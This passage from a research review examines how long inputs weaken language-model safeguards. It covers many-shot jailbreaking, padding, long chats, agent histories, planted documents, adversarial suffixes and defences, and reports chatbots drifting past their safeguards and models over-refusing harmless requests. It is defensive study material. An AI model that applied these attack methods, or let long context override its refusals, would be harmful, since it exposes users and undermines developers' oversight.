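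A general decline in performance does not by itself make a model comply. A model that handles its input poorly might ignore the request, repeat itself or refuse for no reason, and Hadeliya and colleagues saw refusals rise as well as fall. An attack can succeed only if the model loses the ability to refuse before it loses the ability to help. Shah and colleagues report this order for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On Mistral 7B, refusals also became rarer as the text got longer, but successful attacks did not become more common, which suggests that the model was losing both abilities at once.

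The evidence so far fits a mixture of the last two causes, in proportions that differ between models. Separating them would require training copies of one model on short and long safety examples, then measuring refusals and performance on harmless tasks at every length with the same filler. Hadeliya and colleagues measured both but could not retrain their models. Huang and colleagues retrained theirs but tested neither refusals nor harmless tasks across a range of lengths. Kim and colleagues covered the widest range of fillers but did not check whether the models could still answer ordinary questions at 128,000 tokens.

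### Conversations that grow

So far, every long input has come from a researcher who assembled it in advance. Inputs also become long without anyone planning an attack.

Microsoft ran into this problem in February 2023, when it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and users published long conversations in which the chatbot became hostile or declared its love. The company said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies outside its intended tone. It then limited sessions to five turns, which was a crude fix but did address session length, and later relaxed the limit.

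The problem persisted in later models. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most*, a post about users in mental distress, that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it may give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI attributed this to parts of the model's safety training degrading as the conversation grows.

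These are companies' statements about their own products, without published measurements, and neither company identifies length as the cause. A longer chat has more tokens, but it also has more turns, which give the user more chances to rephrase, insist or approach a subject gradually. The model's own replies also accumulate in the context and serve as demonstrations. According to one of Wolf and colleagues' theorems, well-behaved replies make later bad behaviour harder to produce, and by the same reasoning a few bad replies should make it easier.

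The number of turns in a conversation is a poor guide to its length in tokens. Fifteen exchanges of 200 tokens come to 3,000 tokens, about 0.3% of a million-token window, so a chat that Microsoft considered long would be very short by the standards of the padding experiments. A single uploaded report can add 100,000 tokens in one turn. The two kinds of length can also differ in their effect on refusals. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o resisted most many-shot prompts but usually complied with an attack spread over several turns. Developers therefore learn little about safety at the twentieth turn of a conversation by testing with 200,000 tokens of padding, or about safety in a full window by testing persistence over twenty turns.

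To separate the effect of length from that of the number of turns, researchers could present the same text once as a single message and once as many short exchanges, then ask the same final question. They could also keep the number of turns constant and lengthen each one with harmless material. Without such controls, a report that safeguards weaken in "long conversations" may describe the effect of persuasion, accumulated replies or length.

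### Agent histories and retrieved documents

Agents fill their context windows faster than people do because each step adds a tool's output. Without any unusual input from the user, an agent can reach 100,000 tokens by reading forty web pages or log files of 2,500 tokens each. At that length, Grok 4 Fast had already broken down on the easiest AgentHarm tasks.

Unlike padding, an agent's history also records actions the agent has already taken towards a goal, so stopping halfway would break the pattern. In initial experiments, Shah and colleagues found that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, refused a harmful task when they asked for it directly but was more likely to comply when the same request came within a long history of steps. They give no success rates, and the two conditions differed in setting as well as length, so either could explain the result.

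Hadeliya and colleagues come closer to isolating length, but their padding was random tokens, prose or task descriptions. They note that real histories may consist of code or tool logs, which they did not test. They also inserted the padding as one block, whereas a real history alternates between instructions, results and the model's own reasoning, with the relevant parts scattered throughout. Performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task description, as if left over from earlier work, than when it came after. An agent that receives its task at the start and then reads for hours is in the second, less favourable position.

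When a model retrieves documents, anyone who can publish a page or send an email may be able to write part of its input. Researchers usually study this as prompt injection, in which the document contains instructions for the model. The length studies suggest that even text without instructions can change how a model treats a request.

It is unclear how much an outsider could gain this way. In most of these experiments, the person who wanted the harmful answer also controlled the whole prompt. An outsider who only plants a document doesn't write the user's request, and most users don't make harmful requests. The risk is larger for agents that act on their own, because a model that has become less selective may follow a harmful instruction from elsewhere in its input. None of these studies directly tested whether a long context makes agents more likely to follow such instructions.

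Lu and colleagues' results also suggest that a planted document could be short. For the GPT-4o models, most of the loss of safety came with the first 500 words of relevant text. Limiting the total length of retrieved material would do little to prevent that, although it might help models such as Llama 3.1, whose safety kept falling as the documents grew. Lu and colleagues recommend shortening the input to its main points and filtering out material on harmful topics. Filtering would hinder lawyers and moderators who have to read such material for work, and it would not have caught the essays and placeholder text that weakened refusals in Kim and colleagues' tests.

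## Whether the weakness grows with model capability

Better models can work through longer documents and agent histories. Whether they are also easier to jailbreak with long inputs depends partly on what "capability" means. It can mean the number of parameters, skill at in-context learning, the length of input a model can use well, or how much it reasons before answering. These don't always increase together. A developer can give a small model a very long context window, or let a model reason for ten times as long without changing its parameters.

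The weakness can grow in two ways. A longer context window enlarges the attack surface by letting an attacker fit in more text, without changing how the model responds to a given prompt with 100 demonstrations. The model itself can also become easier to jailbreak, so that a new version complies with that same prompt more often than the old one did. Capping the input length reduces the first problem, while the second calls for different training or an outside filter.

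### Larger models in the same family

Anil and colleagues ran many-shot jailbreaking on models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, and fitted a power law to each model's results. The larger models had larger exponents and tended to need fewer demonstrations to reach a given chance of success. The researchers warn that the attack will probably work better on larger models unless developers find a fix that doesn't damage other abilities.

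The evidence is weaker than this warning suggests. The plot labels the five model sizes from "tiny" to "huge" without giving parameter counts, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly the exponent grows with model size. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) values are around 1 or lower, whereas those for long harmful answers are in the hundreds, so the results probably come from yes-or-no personality questions rather than requests for dangerous instructions.

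A larger exponent also doesn't make a model weaker at every prompt length. The table compares two invented models with no floor. The smaller model has an intercept of 4 and an exponent of 0.3, and the larger has an intercept of 8 and an exponent of 0.5.

| Shots | NLL, smaller model | NLL, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 32 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 128 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 512 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

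The larger model is more resistant than the smaller one below 32 shots and less resistant above that. A tester who used only short prompts would conclude that the larger model was safer, but it is less safe against an attacker who can fill a long window.

Kim and colleagues also concluded that larger models are more vulnerable, in their case to meaningless padding. They based this on their Llama results, which included only one model with more than 8 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 results in the previous section's table show no such increase with size.

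Research on other attacks is just as divided. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) cites two earlier studies. Howe and colleagues found that larger models not trained against attacks were modestly, but not reliably, more robust on most tasks. Ren and colleagues found that models with more pretraining compute did worse on jailbreak benchmarks.

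### A formula that includes model size

An appendix to the many-shot paper complicates the finding that exponents grow with size. There, Anil and colleagues propose a "double scaling law" that predicts NLL from the number of demonstrations, n, and the number of parameters, N. With some letters changed, it is:

NLL(n, N) = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + A·(1 + N/N_c)^(−δ)

The first term is the bounded power law described earlier. The second term replaces the floor K with a value that falls as the model grows. A is the size of that term for a very small model, δ determines how fast it falls, and N_c is roughly the number of parameters at which it starts to fall noticeably. The exponent for demonstrations, α, is the same for every model size.

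The team fitted this formula to a family of models older than Claude 2.0, with up to 52 billion parameters. It closely matched results on TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. It did not seem to hold for the psychopathy questions, the only one of the three tests that measures undesirable behaviour.

If the formula did apply to jailbreaks, larger models could still be much more vulnerable than smaller ones with the same exponent. Suppose two models both have a C of 10, an n_c of 1 and an α of 0.5, but the smaller has a floor of 4 and the larger a floor of 1. Lowering the NLL to 5 would take 99 demonstrations on the smaller model and 6 on the larger one.

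Different floors can also be mistaken for different exponents. In this example, ignoring the floors and measuring the slopes on a log-log plot between 1 and 64 shots would give exponents of about 0.18 for the smaller model and 0.31 for the larger. Some of the growth in exponents across the Claude 2.0 family could therefore come from falling floors. Falling floors are unlikely to explain all of it, because the double scaling law already allows for floors that fall with size and still failed on the psychopathy questions.

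The two results have different implications for safety training. If exponents grow with size, the same increase in the intercept, a model's starting resistance, protects a larger model less, because it delays the attack less when the exponent is large. If only the floor changes, each added demonstration lowers the NLL by the same amount on every model, and larger models have a lower NLL throughout.

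On maths problems, a lower floor means that the model is better at finding correct answers. But safety training makes harmful answers less probable, and a larger model might also be better at learning to avoid them. The fits on TruthfulQA and GSM8K cannot show which effect would be stronger.

### Longer usable windows

In these formulas the attacker chooses the number of demonstrations, up to the limit set by the context window. About 12 demonstrations fit in a 4,096-token window, and 2,900 fit in a million tokens. With no floor, that increase divides the NLL by 1.7 if the exponent is 0.1 and by more than 15 if it is 0.5. A longer window therefore helps the attacker much more against a model that learns quickly from its context.

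This calculation assumes that the power law continues to 2,900 demonstrations and that the model can use all of them. A model that makes poor use of input beyond 100,000 tokens may learn little from the later demonstrations, although the extra length could still weaken its refusals. Making models better at using long inputs could therefore help attackers even if the advertised window stays the same.

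Longer windows could also make each successful jailbreak more harmful. Anil and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't know enough to help someone make a dangerous biochemical might manage it with several textbooks in its context. They also worry about agents that receive rewards as they work, because an agent might learn from its own history to earn rewards in ways that override its safety training. The paper doesn't test either prediction.

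### Usefulness and vulnerability as one ability

In *The Alignment Problem in Context*, Millière (2023) argued that language models are vulnerable to hostile prompts for the same reason they are useful. The paper appeared about five months before Anthropic announced many-shot jailbreaking.

Millière, a philosopher, starts from the fact that users can give a model a new task through instructions or examples, without retraining it. Studies of simplified models suggest that in-context learning resembles training: as the network processes the prompt, it reduces its error on the examples, as if they were a small training set. If real models work this way, a prompt full of harmful answers acts like temporary fine-tuning.

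Millière cites Yang and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs was enough to make it break the rules on more than 99% of new test requests. He also cites evidence that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt without erasing its earlier abilities, so examples can bring those abilities back.

Millière concludes that developers will struggle to block harmful prompts without making models less useful. He accepts that this trade-off might disappear above some model size, but in 2023 he saw no compelling evidence that it would. He also expected longer windows to give attackers more room. He questions how much safety developers gain by keeping model weights secret, since a long prompt sent through an API may have much the same effect as fine-tuning.

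A possible reply is that a model can learn which demonstrations to follow. Suppose a moderator gives a model 300 labelled hateful posts and asks it to label another. The model should learn the labelling rule without writing hateful posts itself. Recognising a pattern and acting on it are different things, even if both depend on in-context learning. A model that is better at reading its context might also be better at working out who wrote each part and why.

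Some evidence suggests that training can make models selective about which demonstrations they follow. In tests by Kim and colleagues, instruction tuning made Llama 3.1 8B more resistant to harmful demonstrations but less resistant to harmless ones. The next section covers attempts to train for this selectivity directly.

Millière's account also suggests an answer to the reply. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims can conflict. An attacker who writes most of the prompt can exploit the conflict and influence which demonstrations the model decides to follow. Selectivity is therefore more likely to work if the model has a reason for ignoring the demonstrations and the attacker's text cannot change that reason.

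### Reasoning before answering

Zaremba and colleagues tested a case where the model does have such a reason. They used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before answering. They varied how much the models reasoned and did not train them to resist the attacks.

In the maths tests, each prompt began with an instruction to ignore a marked section and ended with a problem to solve. The attacker controlled only the marked section and filled it with demonstrations of wrong answers. In different versions, the demonstrations gave 42 every time, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer multiplied by seven. The attack succeeded more often with more demonstrations. But for any fixed number of them, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer.

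When the demonstrations multiplied the answer by seven, the attack failed if the model did very little reasoning, became more successful as reasoning increased, and then failed again as reasoning increased further. The team thinks the model at first lacked the computation to follow the pattern. Added capability can therefore make a model more vulnerable before further gains make it safer.

These results support the reply to Millière. In one sample with 22 demonstrations, o1 recognised the pattern, noticed that the pattern came from the section it was supposed to ignore, and solved the problem correctly. But the instruction identified exactly which text to distrust. In an ordinary many-shot jailbreak, the attacker writes the whole prompt, and nothing in it marks the text to distrust.

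The results for harmful requests are less clear. Zaremba and colleagues used requests from StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak benchmark. Many-shot prompts succeeded less than 5% of the time on these requests and up to 25% of the time on a reworded set, where more reasoning did not appear to help. The team attributes this to ambiguity, because the automatic grader counted some fairly harmless replies as failures, including a general description of how people have plagiarised academic work. If so, the test is weak evidence on whether reasoning protects against clearly dangerous requests.

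The team also had 40 people try to jailbreak o1-preview without knowing how much it was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning settings and 22.6 at the highest. At the three middle settings, the average was between 15.6 and 16.8. The testers could use any kind of attack, so this is evidence about jailbreaks in general and not about long prompts.

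Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. In prompts with 64 demonstrations, an attack designed to make the model reason less was very effective on o1-mini and less effective on o1-preview. Attacks also succeeded more often on average in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases, at every setting except the lowest. The team describes some of these cases as unproductive loops, though the longest cases may also have been the hardest.

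### When reasoning doesn't help

Later papers narrowed the claim that reasoning makes models more robust. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but only when the reasoning was hidden from the attacker. When the attacker could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust, probably because harmful information has more places to appear in longer reasoning, even if the final answer is a refusal.

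Hiding the reasoning steps may not be enough, because Wu and Xiang warn that attackers can sometimes extract them. They also warn that models that use tools while reasoning are at risk. Agents with long histories often work this way.

Reasoning may also fail if the model has misread its input. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports a test with images altered to fool AI systems. Claude had to classify the images from descriptions written by another model that the alterations could fool. Giving Claude up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning made it no more robust. The experiment didn't involve long text, but a similar problem could arise if a model misses or misunderstands an important part of a long document.

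### Harmful aims that the model has to infer

The maths tests gave the models a clear rule about what to ignore. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder case, in which the prompt never states the harmful aim. The study tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, under two conditions. The request either appeared word for word in the context or had to be inferred from two to four separate pieces of information. Both conditions ended with the same neutral question, and the context was up to 64,000 tokens long.

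An attack counted as successful only if an automatic judge gave the reply the highest score for fulfilling the harmful request. The table shows the percentage of safe results for some of the models. The last two columns average the results across the paper's three ways of dividing up the information.

| Model | Stated aim, 64,000 tokens | Inferred aim, no added text | Inferred aim, 64,000 tokens |
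|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99% | 89% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 27% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 35% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 72% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Average of all 15 | 95% | 55% | 42% |

Most models refused a stated request even in a long context, but were much less safe when they had to infer the request. Average safety on inferred requests fell as the context grew, but almost all of the decline came within the first 16,000 tokens. It was 43% at that length and 42% at 64,000. In many-shot jailbreaking on Claude 2.0, by contrast, the attack's success rate kept rising with longer prompts.

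The models could often work out what the prompt was asking for but did not reliably refuse it. Fu and colleagues found that the models could piece together harmless aims accurately and that the position of the pieces made little difference, so the problem was not simply that they lost track of the information. A model that couldn't infer the harmful aim couldn't act on it, so this weakness depends on a certain level of capability. Beyond that level, the pattern is less clear. GPT-4o mini, one of the weaker models tested, was safe in only about a third of cases at both lengths.

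Comparing models from the same developer gives mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safer than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 without added text, but 19 points less safe at 64,000 tokens. OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models show a similar but smaller reversal that could be due to chance. At both lengths, Gemini 3 Pro was safer than Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-5.2 was safer than its predecessor. The differences between developers are larger than most of these gaps, so safety training probably matters more than general capability on this test.

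More reasoning made the models refuse more often, especially in longer contexts and when the inference was more complex. Their written reasoning suggested that part of the improvement came from recognising harmful intent more often. But the extra reasoning used more compute, and the models still gave some unsafe answers.

A developer could settle the question of size more directly by giving several sizes of one current model the same safety training, then testing them all with the same demonstrations and the same harmless padding at each length. The Claude 2.0 experiment came close to this design, but it used models from 2023 and had no comparison with padding.

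## Training models to resist long attacks

A model that resists long attacks by itself stays protected wherever it runs, including on computers its developer doesn't control. How long that protection lasts depends on which part of the learning curve the training changes.

A higher intercept only multiplies the number of demonstrations an attacker needs, so a developer who later lengthened the context window could undo the protection. An exponent near zero or a higher floor would protect the model for longer, because either one limits the effect of further demonstrations. Anil and colleagues conclude that an effective fix has to change one of these two. A flat curve helps only if the model refuses when given few demonstrations, since a model that always complies also has a flat curve.

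### Anthropic's experiments

Anil and colleagues first tested ordinary safety training. They measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers at several points during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, and reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for good replies of its own. They used the insult questions for both stages and the deception requests for reinforcement learning. In each case the intercept rose during training, but the exponent did not fall. More training of the same kind would therefore delay the attack but not stop it.

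Reinforcement learning can make a model's probabilities more extreme, which would raise the NLL of any answer the model doesn't favour, harmful or not. To estimate how much of the intercept's rise came from this effect, the team adjusted Claude 2.0's temperature, a setting that makes its probabilities more or less extreme. The best setting lowered the intercept only slightly compared with the rise during training, so most of the rise had another cause.

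Next, the team trained the model directly against the attack. Each example in the new fine-tuning data contained 1 to 10 demonstrations followed by a final question. The demonstration questions, the demonstration answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, which gave eight combinations. The final answer was always harmless. The team wanted the model to reply well whatever came before, without losing its ability to use long prompts.

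The researchers then tested the model with up to 30 demonstrations. After roughly a billion tokens of this training, harmful answers were less likely with few demonstrations, but the exponent had barely changed, so adding harmful demonstrations still made harmful answers more likely at nearly the same rate. When the demonstrations were harmless, the curve for harmless answers became flat because the model already gave such answers and more examples made no difference.

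Targeted reinforcement learning had a similar result. The team took a smaller version of Claude 2.0 that had not yet been through reinforcement learning and replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot prompts of up to 10 demonstrations. Harmful replies received a low reward. The intercept rose again and the exponent stayed the same, even when many-shot prompts made up half of the training mix. The floor changed little in any of these experiments.

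It is unclear how much reinforcement learning helped, because the NLL of harmless answers rose too. Anil and colleagues suggest that the model's style may have drifted from that of the prewritten answers. If so, part of the rise for harmful answers may also come from the change in style rather than from resistance.

The researchers don't rule out that a qualitatively different kind of training could work, but they expect it to be hard to find one that doesn't damage the model's other abilities.

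### A flatter curve on Llama

A year later, one of the same researchers obtained a different result. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks that contained 8 to 65 demonstrations of insults or 8 to 49 of answers to harmful questions, and each ended with an appropriate reply. Half of the attacks used the model's normal role tags and half used invented ones. The other examples were ordinary conversations, to preserve its normal conversational behavior, and number sequences to continue, to preserve its in-context learning.

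They tested the model with up to 48 demonstrations from four sources, two of which had supplied no training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged the replies at the longest prompt length, which was 28 demonstrations for the third source and 48 for the others. Where the judges disagreed, the table gives both results. The slope is the change in the logarithm of NLL each time the number of demonstrations doubles, so a negative slope means the attack still gets stronger as demonstrations are added.

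| Test set | Source used in training | Slope after training | Inappropriate replies before | Inappropriate replies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | Yes | −0.011 | 44–46% | 2% |
| Harmful requests 2 | No | +0.010 | 29% | 1% |
| Harmful requests 3 | No | +0.002 | 21–22% | 4% |
| Insults | Yes | +0.001 | 96–97% | 0–3% |

On three of the four sets, the slope was zero or slightly positive after training. On the second set, more demonstrations made harmful answers less likely. The model may have learned to treat a long run of harmful exchanges as a warning sign that becomes clearer as the run grows. If so, the training might not help against long harmless text, which weakened refusals in some of Kim and colleagues' tests.

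The slope alone is a poor guide to how safe the model is, and the judged replies are stronger evidence of protection. Before training, the insult curve had a slope of −0.013, about the same as that of the curve for the first set of harmful requests after training. Yet the untrained model gave insulting replies almost every time with 48 demonstrations, while the trained one answered only 2% of the harmful requests. The results differ because the curves have different heights and the two kinds of answer relate differently to their NLL.

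### Side effects

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones too. Ackerman and Panickssery tested for this with 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that look harmful, all from the public benchmark OR-Bench. The trained model refused fewer of the harmless requests than the original did, and it refused the harmful ones at least as often.

The trained model mostly kept its conversation skills. On MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 to grade two-turn conversations, it scored 7.73 to the original's 7.85, a difference well within chance. But when the judges compared the two models' replies at the end of long harmless conversations, they preferred the original's 52% to 59% of the time and the trained model's 18% to 23%. The trained model explained less and used fewer lists. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations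 would fix this. On one set of conversations that called for a refusal, the judges strongly preferred the trained model, whose refusals addressed the request instead of repeating a stock phrase.

In a test of in-context learning, both models learned equally well from up to 64 examples that paired a string of 16 ones and zeros with the word "odd" or "even". The test is narrow because the training data had included number puzzles in a similar format. It doesn't show whether the model can still learn from examples with unpleasant content, such as a moderator's collection of labelled hateful posts.

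Ackerman and Panickssery also tried to help the model keep track of who had written each part of the prompt. They added one vector to the model's activations for the user's text and another for the assistant's. After training, the model could use these vectors to identify the assistant's words perfectly in an artificial task, but this skill did not carry over to refusing many-shot attacks. No version of the method reliably outperformed fine-tuning alone.

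### Why the two results differ

The two teams' experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 family | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Demonstrations in training | 1 to 10 | 8 to 65 for insults, 8 to 49 for harmful requests |
| Demonstrations in testing | 1 to 30 | 0 to 48 |
| Role tags in training attacks | Not deliberately varied | Half normal, half invented |
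| NLL measure | Whole answer | Average per token |
| Judged replies after targeted training | Not reported | Yes |

The most important difference is how the test lengths compared with the training lengths. Anil and colleagues tested prompts with three times as many demonstrations as the longest in training, while Ackerman and Panickssery stayed within the range they had trained on. Their result shows that a model can learn to resist attacks of familiar lengths, including attacks built from unfamiliar requests, but it is not direct evidence about longer attacks.

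Attack length cannot easily explain the whole disagreement. If Anthropic's training had worked up to 10 demonstrations and failed beyond that, the curve should have been flat at first and then bent downwards, but Anil and colleagues report no such bend.

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the invented role tags and report that the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set without them. Varied tags may force the model to recognise the attack by its content instead of its format. This explanation is plausible, but the model was also much smaller, and Meta had already trained it against many-shot jailbreaking.

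If all answers have the same number of tokens, dividing their NLL by that number lowers the line on a log-log plot without changing its slope. If the answers differ in length, long ones count for more in the whole-answer average, so the choice between whole-answer and per-token NLL could change the slope somewhat.

A larger problem with both measures is that most of an answer's NLL comes from its wording. Suppose training makes the first word of a compliant answer 1,000 times less likely. That could turn compliance into refusal, but it adds only 6.9 to the NLL. In Anthropic's tests of targeted training, the totals for harmful requests were roughly 250 to 330, so the change would be under 3%. The exponent could therefore stay almost the same while the model's behaviour changed a great deal. Success rates for the retrained Claude models would show whether their behaviour changed.

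### The size of Llama's context window

Ackerman and Panickssery limited their prompts to 8,192 tokens, which they give as the context window of Llama 3.1 8B. The model actually accepts 128,000 tokens, and Kim and colleagues ran it at that length. Ackerman and Panickssery's tests therefore covered about a sixteenth of the context window available to an attacker.

They estimate that on the first set of harmful requests, where the slope stayed negative, the attack would start to work again at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They present this as four times the length of the context window, but it is only a quarter of the window's actual length, so the attack would fit.

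The forecast also depends heavily on the assumption that jailbreaks begin when NLL falls to about 1.0 per token. When the attacker had to use invented role tags, the original model still replied appropriately 99% of the time at a slightly lower NLL. Using that lower value as the threshold moves the forecast from 256 demonstrations to more than 10,000, because the fitted line is so flat that even a small further drop in NLL takes many more demonstrations.

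Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that the curve might start to fall again in longer prompts. They think this is unlikely because Anil and colleagues saw steady slopes up to hundreds of demonstrations, and they say training on longer attacks might reduce the problem if it arose. But Anil and colleagues measured those slopes in models without the new training, so the slopes cannot show how far the flattening extends.

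### From short attacks to long ones

Training on long attacks takes a lot of compute, so developers would benefit if training on short ones were enough. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that it can be, though for a different kind of attack, the adversarial suffix. (This is not the team that tested inferred requests in the previous section.) An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens that a search program chooses to make a model comply with the harmful request before it. In adversarial training, the developer generates such attacks against the model and trains it to refuse them.

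*"Short-length" Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend "Long-length" Jailbreak Attacks* argues that a model can learn to resist an adversarial suffix of length M by training only on suffixes with a length proportional to √M. If an attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, the training suffixes need only become twice as long.

The proof concerns a much simpler system, a one-layer transformer with linear attention that learns to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains N clean examples, followed by M further examples that an attacker has altered within a fixed limit to make the final prediction as wrong as possible. With d as the number of dimensions in the data, the expected squared error after adversarial training is at most:

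O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

M_train and M_test are the numbers of altered examples in training and testing, and O(·) leaves out constant factors. Only the last term depends on the attack's length, and it stays the same if M_train grows with the square root of M_test. This is because the bound divides the strength of the test attack by the square of the training attack's strength. For attacks that are short relative to the prompt, strength grows roughly as the square of the length, which gives M_test²/M_train⁴.

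The theorem has limited implications for many-shot jailbreaking. It assumes that the altered part of the prompt is at most comparable in length to the clean part, so that the model doesn't "forget" the original prompt, but a many-shot attacker writes nearly all of the prompt. The theorem also depends on constants that nobody has measured for a real language model, so a developer cannot use it to conclude that training on 10 demonstrations protects against 100. In Anthropic's experiment, training on up to 10 demonstrations did not flatten the curve even up to 30.

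Fu and colleagues also ran experiments on five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Vicuna, Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. They trained on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and tested on suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens, using 100 harmful requests. When the test attack used the same search method as training, its success rate rose with the ratio of the square root of the test suffix length to the training suffix length. The correlation was above 0.7 on all five models. Training on 20-token suffixes cut success rates by at least 30% in every experiment, including those with 120-token suffixes. This training took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

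These correlations support the idea that moderately short training attacks help against longer ones. Success would probably also correlate with M_test / M_train or a similar ratio, so the correlations aren't evidence for the square root in particular. The pattern was less consistent with other search methods. Two of the four showed no correlation on most models, mainly because training had already reduced their success rates to nearly zero.

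Results against attacks without suffixes better indicate whether the protection carries over to demonstrations. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate on Vicuna of PAIR, which uses a second language model to write its attacks, from 84% to 42%. Training on 50-token suffixes reduced it less, to 55%. Fu and colleagues suggest that suffixes and other attacks may work through different mechanisms. Their longest suffix was also about a third as long as a single 340-token demonstration in the Claude 2.0 tests.

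### Safety training on long documents

Huang and colleagues trained models at lengths closer to real long-context use. In earlier results from their LongSafety dataset, safety examples with long documents helped more than the same examples without them. They also compared their data with two existing collections of short safety examples, each mixed with general training on long texts. These collections raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the team's long-context test by only 1.5 and 3.2 points, and changed Qwen2.5 7B's by less than a point in either direction.

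Training on long examples also helped models resist short attacks. On a set of short prompts designed to defeat safety training, Llama scored 33.7 after training with long examples and 13.8 after training without them. Qwen scored 35.7 and 14.7, respectively. Developers with the resources to train on long examples may therefore gain protection against both long and short attacks.

The evidence that this training extends to still longer inputs is weaker. Huang and colleagues trained six models on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and tested them with limits of 64,000 and 128,000. All six improved at both limits, but by very different amounts:

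| Model | Limit of 64,000 tokens, before and after | Limit of 128,000 tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8 → 52.2 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.3 → 51.9 | 43.7 → 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.8 → 64.8 | 49.6 → 64.6 |

The test is again multiple-choice, and the higher limits leave many of its questions unchanged. Still, most of the improvement came within the first 400 training steps, or about 3,200 examples. Ackerman and Panickssery used a similar number, which suggests that the amount of data need not be a serious obstacle.

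Training-time defences require access to a model's parameters and extra compute, as Chen and colleagues point out. Their own 2026 defence needs no training. *LongGuard* (2026) also avoids fine-tuning. It addresses failures on long inputs in guard models, which are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. Training-free methods are also available to customers who use a model only through an API and cannot change its weights.

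## Defences outside the model's weights

A company that runs a model can edit prompts before the model processes them, check inputs and outputs with a separate program, or adjust the model's computations as it runs. Customers who use the model through an API can do only the first two.

### Warnings and refusal examples

Anil and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt on Claude 2.0. In the first, a paragraph before the user's text told the model that the question might be a trick and that it was free to refuse, and a one-line reminder followed the final question. The second, which Wei and colleagues had proposed, put 20 harmful questions, each answered with a refusal, before the user's text to counteract demonstrations of compliance.

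The team attacked the model with 8 to 205 demonstrations, using 256 harmful questions. With 205 demonstrations, the model answered 61% of the questions with no defence, 54% with the refusal examples and 2% with the warnings. The warnings kept this share low however many demonstrations the team used, while the refusal examples never helped much.

The paper's main text says these figures are for deception requests, but its appendix says the questions came from all the harm categories. The appendix is almost certainly right, because in the main experiment Claude 2.0 answered 73% of deception requests at 205 shots, while its average across the four categories was 59%, much closer to 61%.

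In Anthropic's announcement, Anil and colleagues credit the drop from 61% to 2% to one of a group of methods that classify and modify the prompt. The paper describes only added warnings in this test, with no classifier, so the 2% measures the warnings alone. The announcement compares these methods to Anthropic's handling of election questions, where a system identifies relevant queries and then adds context. If Anthropic added warnings only to prompts that a classifier had flagged, the protection would also depend on how many attacks the classifier caught.

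The refusal examples probably failed because 205 compliant answers outweighed 20 refusals. More refusals might have helped, but Anil and colleagues considered it impractical to adjust a defence to the size of each attack. Every harmless prompt would also need the extra text.

Warnings add very few tokens, but they might make a model refuse harmless requests, a question Anil and colleagues left to future work. They reported only success rates for this test, not the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of harmful answers, so it is unclear whether the warnings reduced the exponent or only raised the intercept. Either change would keep the success rate near zero up to 205 shots, but a higher intercept alone might not be enough against the 2,900 demonstrations that fit in a million-token window.

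### Removing role tags

A company that hosts a model can delete role tags from the user's text. An attacker inventing a conversation then has to mark the speakers with made-up labels. Ackerman and Panickssery simulated this defence on Llama 3.1 8B by attacking the model with randomly chosen, plausible-looking labels.

The table shows how the slope changed and how resistant the model was at the longest prompt length, measured as the logarithm of the NLL per token (higher is better). "Both" means the fine-tuned model from the previous section against an attacker who must use made-up labels.

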